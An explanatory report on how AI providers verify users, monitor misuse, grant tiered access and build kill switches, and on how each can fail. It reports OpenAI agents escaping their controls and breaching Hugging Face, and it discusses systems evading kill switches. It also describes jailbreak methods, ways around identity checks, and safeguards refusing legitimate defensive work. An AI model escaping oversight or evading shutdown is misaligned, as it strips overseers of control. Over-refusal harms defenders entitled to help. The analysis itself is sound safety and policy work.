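# Identity checks, misuse monitoring and kill switches for AI systems

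## How AI systems are reached, misused and cut off

Identity checks, misuse monitoring and kill switches are safeguards against people who use AI systems to do harm. An identity check establishes who a user is. Misuse monitoring looks for signs of abuse in users' requests and the system's responses. A kill switch is any mechanism built in advance to stop an AI system quickly, in whole or in part. All three need an intermediary between the user and the model, and whether one exists depends on how the model reaches its users.

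### Three routes to a model

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of release, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models published with their weights, training data and code. The most important factor in stopping misuse is who runs the file: the developer, a cloud company that resells access, or someone who has downloaded it.

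A hosted model runs on machines its provider controls, and users reach it over a network, either through a chatbot or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it requests. API users identify themselves with a key, a secret string tied to an account. The developer of such a model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it for what, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. This slightly overstates what the developer can see, because the person using an account may not be the person it appears to belong to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes the Claude models, describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers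 thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi, and had no direct relationship with Anthropic.

Cloud platforms split the developer's role in different ways. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the Claude models, and Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. AWS knows the customer by a cloud account and a payment method. Before first using an Anthropic model, the customer also fills in a form giving a company name, a website and an intended use. But AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, and one of the platform's two network endpoints does not require the form, according to AWS's *Request access to models*. The form records what customers say about themselves, so it falls well short of identity verification, which means checking that an account belongs to a real, named person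 or organisation. If a customer breaks the rules or ignores questions about its use, AWS may suspend its access to one model or to all of Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

Who can review a customer's prompts depends on the cloud platform and its current terms. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. Under the current terms, in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the material for up to 30 days, may review it, and does not pass it to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the Claude service on Microsoft's platform, even where it runs on Microsoft's machines, and reviews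 content that its safety systems flag, while Microsoft handles subscriptions and billing. But for models that Microsoft hosts itself, Microsoft processes the prompts and does not share them with the developer.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, either at home or through an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and researchers can test the model in ways a closed service does not allow. But nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Bengio and colleagues note that sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can take one down, but that this deters only casual wrongdoers, because motivated ones can find or keep a copy. Motivated wrongdoers can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, that is, training it a little further on examples of their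 choosing. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If the lag stays that short, a kill switch on a hosted model can withhold a given level of ability for less than a year before people can download something comparable.

| Route | Who can see the use | Who knows the user | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
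| Hosted by the developer | The developer | The developer, as far as the account details are true | The developer |
| Cloud: Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS directly; Anthropic through the conditions it sets for access |
| Cloud: Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Microsoft, through the subscription | Anthropic at the model, Microsoft at the account |
| Downloaded open weights | Whoever runs the machine | Possibly nobody; an inference provider knows its customers | Whoever runs the machine |

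### The main kinds of misuse

Anthropic's misuse report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and sorts them into cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and the copying of models. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new and could only include misuse it caught, so the cases are good evidence of what people can do with a hosted model but don't reliably show how often they do it.

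Cyberattacks are the best documented form of misuse. One group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and its methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. It used AI agents, models that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision, to check whether security products had detected its malware. If any had, the agents rewrote the malware and tried again until nothing flagged it. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis left out bans with too little detail to examine.

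Concern about the use of AI to develop weapons rests more on tests than on incidents. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Misuse is difficult to identify because a defender and an attacker can ask the same question. For example, someone who asks about the weak points of national plans against biological threats may be writing such a plan.

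Fraud often looks harmless in a single conversation. Anthropic found a network of dating apps in which Claude played invented people, about three for every real one, and sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator had instructed the model never to admit to being automated. Each conversation, read on its own, looked like one from an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the charging scheme behind it was visible in any of them.

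Developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". They routinely distill their own models, but illicit distillation uses someone else's, covertly and at scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, it was attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July alone to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic presents this as a safety problem because the student gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. That is plausible, though the company would also have a commercial reason to object.

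### Misuse by a person and a system out of control

The AI systems in all of these cases, including the espionage group's largely autonomous agents, did roughly what the people running them wanted. Autonomy alone does not make a system rogue. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, and they class loss of control, where a system operates outside anyone's control, as a malfunction.

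OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. No malicious customer was involved, so identity checks and bans would not have helped. OpenAI's remedy is a monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff. The company believes the current version would have alerted them more than a day before the breach.

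The same kill switch is often proposed for both runaway AI and misuse. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with advanced AI, asked for a mandatory off-switch in all advanced systems to guard against runaway AI and misuse by "rival authorities". Kevin Bocek of the security company Venafi had earlier proposed a switch tied to identity, in which software would authenticate every call to a model and cut any connection it could not verify. ITPro's *AI needs 'kill switch' and open source influence to remain safe* lists Bocek's three threats as theft, compromise and escape, in which the model turns hostile and copies itself elsewhere. The article credits the identity-linked switch with preventing theft and compromise, but not escape.

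A fraudster cannot stop a provider from closing an account, so their best move is to come back under another name. An AI system acting against its operator might interfere with the kill switch, or already be running somewhere the switch does not reach. Axios points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not shut them down. A switch's success against fraudsters therefore does not show that it would work against a system trying to evade it.

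### How the safeguards divide the work

Identity checks keep some people from using an AI system and attach a name to what the others do with it. Monitoring detects misuse, and a kill switch stops the system. Each does a job the others don't, and the terms for their parts come up wherever providers or regulators discuss them.

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, borrowed from banking, requires companies to identify customers and judge their risk before serving them. Tiered access gives more capable or less restricted models only to users who pass stronger checks. Anthropic sells Claude Fable to the public and limits the related Claude Mythos models to approved partners. It saw no distillation attempts against two of the Mythos models, which could mean that the checks work or only that few people had access.

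Monitoring usually starts with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. A monitor can wrongly flag a harmless request or user, which is called a false positive. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a safety researcher may lose an account for testing a model's weaknesses. A monitor can also miss harmful requests, and people cause such misses on purpose with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks put the request in Morse code or in a language that is rare in the training data. Others split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. One public effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

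A classifier that checks one request at a time has little evidence of misuse when someone splits a harmful task into smaller requests. Anomaly monitoring can help because it looks for unusual patterns across requests and accounts. This requires stored records of past use, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives that as the reason for keeping prompts and answers from the company's most capable models for 30 days.

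Kill switches vary in how much they stop. At one extreme, credential revocation cancels the digital keys that a single account, program or agent needs in order to act. At the other is the shutdown of a whole model, as with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Several proposals from members of the US Congress would let the government block a dangerous model. Remote disablement lets someone elsewhere switch off a system that is already in use, without the user's cooperation. This is easy on the provider's own machines but hard on anyone else's. One suggested workaround is time-limited authorisation, which is permission to run that expires unless someone renews it. Before renewing it, a distant authority could check the machine using remote attestation, a cryptographic proof the machine sends of what hardware and software it is running.

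The Alibaba case shows why each safeguard depends on the others. At its peak the operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is at most about 850 per account, which a busy software team might reach, so no single account had to look unusual. Monitoring could instead detect the pattern across accounts, including a fixed prompt added to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic then banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, opened with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The ban worked as designed but achieved little, because the accounts were easy to replace and not tied to any verified person.

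Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, so that it can target the whole network. It can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts whose holders do not provide that proof.

Better identity checks at sign-up would not have been enough either. Proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so their requests appear to come from those companies. In one of the cyber cases, an attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to target other organisations. Only a change in how the key is used can expose such an intruder, and the right response is to revoke the key but let the victim keep its account.

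### When a safeguard cannot be reached

Safeguards can also fail, as when a classifier crashes or a machine loses contact with the server that renews its permission. A fail-open system keeps running when this happens, while a fail-closed system stops. The Future of Life Institute's proposed licences for AI chips are fail-closed, because a chip would need regular signals from authorised servers and would disable itself if the checks failed. AWS applies similar logic to monitoring. Customers whose settings forbid data retention get an error message when they try to use Claude Fable 5, unless they have an exemption. OpenAI's new procedure is also closer to fail-closed, since staff who receive an alert must pause the agents unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

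When a safeguard stops working, a model can fail closed, which means it shuts down, or fail open, which means it keeps running without the safeguard. Failing closed is probably the cautious choice for a model that could help with a weapon. But if a hospital has built its records system on the same model, an outage at a licence server would also take down the hospital's records system. Failing open would avoid this, but it gives attackers a reason to disable the safeguard first.

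## Checking who a user is

Identity checks are meant to keep banned users from returning. The Alibaba operators could replace a banned account for very little money. If an account requires a passport and a matching face, a banned user needs another passport and someone whose face matches it. The checks may also deter some people from the start, because the provider can link their requests to their names.

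An age check differs from an identity check, although it may also involve an ID or a selfie. Anthropic runs its age checks through the company Yoti and receives only a pass or a fail, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. It learns from a pass that the user is at least 18, but not who the user is.

### The steps of a check

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026 with Persona Identities, a company that verifies people for other businesses, as TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported.

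An identity check starts when some event prompts the provider to ask for proof. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. These terms are broad enough to let Anthropic check almost anyone. When the company changed its privacy policy in June 2026 to cover the checks, its spokesperson Michael Aciman described a narrower scope. He said the new policy applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The two descriptions don't fit together well, since a user can try to use a restricted capability without having done anything suspicious.

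The user then selects the region that issued their ID and photographs the document. Anthropic accepts original, physical photo IDs from most governments, such as passports, driving licences and national identity cards, if they are legible, undamaged and in date. It rejects photocopies, scans, screenshots and photos of photos, as well as digital IDs, temporary paper IDs, and student, employee, library and bank cards. The ban on copies makes forgery harder, because editing an image of a passport is much easier than altering the passport itself. Software reads the document and checks for signs that it is false or altered.

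The user then takes a live selfie, usually with a phone. The software turns the selfie and the portrait on the document into templates, which are lists of numbers describing the geometry of a face, and measures how similar they are. If the similarity is above a set threshold, the software treats the faces as a match. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more legitimate users whose passport photos are old.

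A liveness test checks whether a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo, a screen or a mask. Some tests ask the user to turn their head, while others only analyse the image. Without this step, someone with a stolen passport could hold up a picture of its owner.

If all of this succeeds, the provider knows that an apparently genuine document belongs to a person who was present during the check, but not who will use the account afterwards.

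A user who fails the check can try again several times, and Anthropic says that better lighting or a different ID fixes most failures. Someone who runs out of attempts can ask for help through a form. Banned users can appeal through a separate form, which goes to the company's Safeguards team. Persona, not Anthropic, stores the ID and the selfie, but Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal.

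### How often honest users fail

The best public measurement comes from *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024). The researchers worked with the General Services Administration, a US federal agency, to test five commercial products on 3,991 people. Participants used their own phones in their own surroundings and took new photos of their ID and face for each product. The researchers counted an error whenever a product rejected a genuine person with a matching document, whichever step caused the rejection.

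The five products wrongly rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of genuine users. For two of them, the rate also differed between demographic groups. The product with the 15.8% rate rejected more than 21% of Black participants and more than 21% of participants with the darkest skin tones. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants at an unusually low rate.

These rates may be too high or too low for a real service. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to retake a bad photo. But the study left out people who gave up partway through, some for technical reasons. The researchers also kept the vendors anonymous, so readers cannot identify a figure for Persona.

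Retries help both honest users and impostors. A second attempt would cut the 10.5% failure rate to about 1.1% if failures were pure chance, but the real reduction is smaller because a worn card or a poor camera is likely to fail twice. If a forged document had a hypothetical 5% chance of passing each time, it would have about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A provider therefore has a reason to limit retries, even though this locks out some honest people.

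Fatima and colleagues did not test impostors, so they could not measure how often forgeries get through. That rate matters more for preventing misuse than the one they measured.

### The rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI started earlier, in April 2025, with a process called Verified Organization that gave developers access to its advanced models if they showed a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). An "organisation" here is an account on OpenAI's developer platform, which can belong to a single person.

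OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently requires a check on the business for some products, a check on a person for others, and both for still others. Advertisers, for example, need only the business check, which is close to a know-your-customer check. A business gives its legal name, address and contact details, and describes its activities or how it intends to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and evidence that the person filling in the form is authorized to do so. It may compare the answers with official registers and screen the business for risk, and it can approve the application, decline it or ask for more information.

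Anthropic asks businesses for less paperwork but always checks an individual's identity too. Someone verifying an organisation must provide its legal name, address and registration number, along with their own photo ID and possibly a selfie. The rules for organisations are new. In June 2026, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* covered only individuals.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
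|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use of certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, or a flag on the account | A request for certain products, features, models or programmes |
| Accepted ID | Original photo ID from most countries | Original photo ID from supported countries, including residence permits and work authorisation cards |
| Refused ID | Copies, digital IDs, temporary paper IDs, non-government cards | Much the same |
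| Accounts per person | No stated limit | One account or organisation |
| After a failed check | Several attempts, then a help form | A retry or appeal only if the notice offers one; no manual override |
| Cost of failing | Possibly the account | The new product or model; existing access continues |

The last two rows are related. OpenAI can be strict about retries because a developer who fails keeps whatever access they had, and it has been very strict. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, posted on the company's forum in May 2026, CHENCHAOHSUN blamed a failed check on a language mismatch in the software that reads the document. CHENCHAOHSUN was told that the system did not support retries and that support staff could not reset it. Another developer, ryanlldridge, was rejected after submitting a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical card, and could not apply again. Both seem to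 have been honest users who made a small mistake or were affected by one.

Failing Anthropic's check can have worse consequences, and in some reported cases passing it did not help. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was a paying customer living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Another, in Georgia, published a letter from the company that cited "a large number of signals" of rule-breaking without naming any. Anthropic's published policy restricts where people may use Claude and does not mention citizenship. Some users with Chinese passports passed, even though Claude is not available in China either.

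Anthropic had not commented, and the cause remains unclear. One possible explanation is that its systems treat a passport from an unsupported country as evidence that the user is there. That would be a poor inference for someone living abroad, because a passport shows citizenship, not residence. But the complaints come from people who chose to post about their bans, and some may have broken other rules.

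Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so slightly more than one appeal in ten succeeded. These figures cover bans of every kind. They do not show how often bans were mistaken, since most banned users never appealed. Many presumably deserved the ban or found it easier to open another account.

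### Whom to check, and when

A provider could check every user. Biometric Update quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that about 800 million people were using its systems in April 2025. If all of them had used the most accurate product that Fatima and colleagues tested, about 84 million would have failed on their first attempt, assuming the same failure rate. Many would have passed on a second attempt, but the provider would still have had to turn away or individually help a very large number of people who had done nothing wrong. It would also have had to collect identity documents from hundreds of millions who were never going to misuse the model.

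Checking only flagged users avoids most of this. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) describes the scheme this way. But the check can be no better than the monitoring that triggers it. Attackers can avoid showing a passport by never triggering a flag, or by abandoning a flagged account and opening another. The provider also learns nothing about the nationality of unflagged users, which became important in the shutdown of two Claude models in June 2026.

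A check at sign-up stops throwaway accounts before anyone has used them for harm, but the owner can pass the check and then sell the account. A check at the moment of a risky request tests whoever is using the account now. This works in a chatbot, where the user is present and can take a selfie, but it works badly for software that sends requests through an API overnight, because the provider can only block the request until someone is available to complete the check.

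OpenAI's approach lies between these. The company requires customers to prove their identity before using certain models or features, regardless of what they use them for. People who only want the ordinary models don't need to verify, and the provider doesn't have to recognise dangerous requests. Both companies can also make verified identity one condition for giving security experts wider access.

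Whether a provider should verify a person or an organisation depends on who is sending the requests. If a company has 500 engineers, one employee's passport establishes very little about the rest. The company's registration is more useful, because the provider can hold the company responsible for its staff and ask it to find whoever misused the system. But a registered company may be a shell, and checking its number against an official register will not reveal that. Asking for both a business record and a named person, as Anthropic does, is a reasonable compromise, because it at least gives the provider someone to contact if the company turns out to be a shell.

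### Checks by cloud companies

Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no account with its developer. But the larger models need more computing power than most people own, and many users rent it. The company that owns the machines may then be the only one able to ask who the user is.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making such checks compulsory for "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the business of renting out servers, storage and networks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that US providers and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes. The proposal aimed to stop foreign attackers from using American cloud services. The duty to verify would apply to foreign customers, but providers would have to ask all customers for some information to find out which ones were foreign.

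Providers would collect a customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, according to the National Law Review. For companies, they would also record the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the business. This would help expose shell companies that a registration number does not reveal. Providers would also have to report the training of large AI models.

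i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's definition of IaaS was so vague that it could cover virtually any online service that accepts input from users. It also saw little evidence that the checks would work. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shared the rule's aim but called the proposed solutions ineffective. i2Coalition had a stake, since the companies it represents would have borne the cost, but the doubt about effectiveness is fair. An attacker can give a cloud company throwaway details as easily as the Alibaba operators gave them to Anthropic, so the rule would help only if providers verified what they collected.

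The Department of Commerce has not put its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* into force. In May 2026, AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal.

Checks on cloud customers have since entered US law through export controls on AI chips. A January 2026 rule lets companies apply for licences to export certain advanced chips below a set performance level (Federal Register, 2026). To get one, the applicant must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. According to BIS, the applicant must also list any remote users located in, or with a parent company headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

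A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad even if shipping those chips to it required a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that the export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. BIS (2026) described the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

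The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, in one data centre or across several linked ones. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

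The 2026 rules concern large amounts of computing power and where a customer's parent company is based, and neither does what the 2024 proposal would have done. A fraudster who rents eight chips to run an open-weight model is far below the November threshold, and no general US rule requires the cloud company to ask for a passport.

### How people get past a check

A forger has to defeat the document check, and the requirement for an original card makes that harder. Someone using a borrowed or stolen passport has a genuine document but has to defeat the face match. They might look like the owner or use a synthetic face, a computer-generated image or video made to resemble the portrait. Liveness tests are meant to catch synthetic faces, but a test that looks for screens and masks in front of the camera can miss a fake video sent directly to the software.

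Someone can get past an identity check without forging anything by paying a stranger to complete it with the stranger's own passport and face, then taking over the account. A better face matcher would not prevent this, because the passport is real and the face matches it. OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person helps, because the buyer needs a new stranger for every account.

A person can also bypass an identity check by stealing a verified account or its API key, without needing a willing seller. The provider verified the owner months ago and does not check identity again when a request arrives with the key.

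Resellers hide the user in another way, as Moonshot did with its customers. A properly registered reseller whose honest director has a valid passport may still pass along requests from thousands of people unknown to the provider. The 2024 proposal tried to address this in cloud computing by extending the identification duty to foreign resellers. That works only if resellers check their customers properly, and a reseller whose customers use it to avoid checks has little reason to do so.

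Some people who mean harm will pass an identity check, because a first-time offender with a real passport and a clean record looks the same as any other customer.

An unreliable identity check can still be useful if it makes accounts more expensive. Suppose a provider bans each account after 50 harmful requests. If a new account costs $1, each request costs 2 cents. If identity checks raise the price to $100, because the buyer now has to pay for a forged document or pay a stranger to take the check, each request costs $2. An operation that needs a million requests uses 20,000 accounts, so its bill rises from $20,000 to $2 million. If each person is allowed only one account, the operation also has to find 20,000 people.

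The number of requests an account makes before it is shut down matters as much as its price. If better monitoring shut down each account after five requests instead of 50, the $100 account would cost $20 per request. If monitoring were slow and the account lasted ten days at the Alibaba operation's peak rate, about 850 requests a day, the $100 would add little more than a cent to each request.

Someone who needs only one answer has to buy a whole account, which raises the price from $1 to $100. Having to pay $100 is unlikely to stop someone who is seriously trying to build a weapon, and they would pay nothing if they were willing to use their own passport.

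## Giving verified users wider access

Providers also use identity checks to decide which users get fewer restrictions. Most of these schemes are for computer security work, where defenders and attackers often need the same help.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

In December 2025, the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, announced a critical flaw that let outsiders run commands on a server. A company that has installed the fix can check that it works by attacking its own server with a test exploit, a small program that uses the flaw. An attacker can use the same program against companies that haven't installed the fix. The company and the attacker might send a model the same request, so a classifier cannot tell them apart from the text alone.

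Attackers and defenders can make the same request, so a provider that treats all users alike has to help both or refuse both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models. Tiered access lets the provider also consider who the user is when deciding whether to help.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

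OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published in May 2026, describes three levels of access and uses the React flaw to show the difference. At the default level, GPT-5.5 would not write the exploit but offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions of the software. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit, a vulnerable server to test it on, and instructions. It refused to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model at the top level, wrote a program to attack the site and tested it on the practice server.

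The middle level was for most security teams and covered work such as analysing malware, finding and ranking vulnerabilities, and checking patches. OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding in a system or staying there after a break-in. The top level was a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, who could use it for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). OpenAI had mainly trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable.

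From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account security. Organisations could instead attest that their staff signed in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware key.

The programme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access and has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August. At launch, Blue removed the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model could still refuse because of its own training. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to perform better at some specialised tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Blue raised the share that Sol completed only slightly, from 1.5% with standard safeguards to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber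 completed 95.0%.

Under OpenAI's current rules, Blue also leaves the standard safeguards on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, unchanged. Changing them requires Red, which only organisations can apply for. The strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval. After approval, an administrator must still enable the access, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also switch it on for each request. Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass the access on to their own customers.

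### Anthropic's public and restricted models

Anthropic at first did not release its strongest model to the public. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Under the arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems, including through penetration testing.

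In June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, went to Glasswing partners. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works the same way. The public version seems to perform almost as well outside the restricted areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards.

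In October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and began moving Glasswing members into the highest. All three include Mythos models, so the benefit of a higher tier is looser safeguards.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations |
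| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research | Organisations |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each, after a review involving the US government |

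### Similar schemes for biology

OpenAI gives selected institutions more detailed answers to biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons, but still blocks anything associated with weaponisation, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It also offers a specialised model, GPT‑Rosalind. To use it, organisations must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

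In August 2026, Anthropic's public Fable models were blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, and the company was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models. Researchers can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work does not loosen the biology safeguards. This makes sense because experience in penetration testing doesn't show that someone can be trusted to work with pathogens.

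### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating what an intruder had done inside its systems. It did not yet know that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's models. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events, so the company tried to analyse it with leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

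Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, complained that a company under attack needs tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or flag its account, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). His business is built around open models, so he has an interest in the argument, but the complaint is reasonable because Hugging Face was a well-known company doing plainly defensive work. The company also said that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

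The Hugging Face case is a good argument for tiered access, provided that defenders enrol early. OpenAI's programme had listed malware analysis since May, although Diana Kelley of Noma Security said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme only after the intrusion. Applying during an attack may take too long, since even Anthropic's fastest review now has a two-day target.

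A local model also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, on Hugging Face's own machines. An access tier for verified users of a hosted model usually cannot offer that. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident.

### Intent and permission

Vetting can reduce the share of attackers among users with wider access, even though a verified name doesn't reveal what its owner intends. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people want test exploits and 500 of them are attackers. If vetting admits 90% of the defenders and 4% of the attackers, 8,550 defenders and 20 attackers get access. The attackers' share falls from 5% to about 0.2%, but vetting also turns away 950 defenders. The result depends heavily on how many attackers pass, and those who pass get a more permissive model than they had before.

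An honest tester can also attack the wrong system. In OpenAI's example from May, the user gave GPT-5.5-Cyber the address of a live website without saying who owned it, and the model wrote the attack program anyway. OpenAI acknowledged that widening access would require more confidence about which systems people target and whether they have permission. Its current rules leave customers responsible for this. In its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks companies with their own testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Both approaches depend largely on the customer's word. A provider could instead ask for technical proof that the customer controls the target, but this would be awkward for testing firms, whose targets belong to their clients.

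Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent. Because a careful attacker will not reveal malicious intent, both companies keep monitoring verified users, and Anthropic normally requires those users to let it retain their data.

The Hugging Face intrusion also shows that a user's good intentions may not be enough, since it happened while OpenAI was testing its models with reduced refusals. A verified customer's agent could go beyond its instructions in the same way. OpenAI says reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse and from misalignment, where a model pursues something its operator did not intend. It advises customers to run security work in isolated environments and to have a separate automated check review risky actions before the agent takes them.

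### Stolen accounts and insiders

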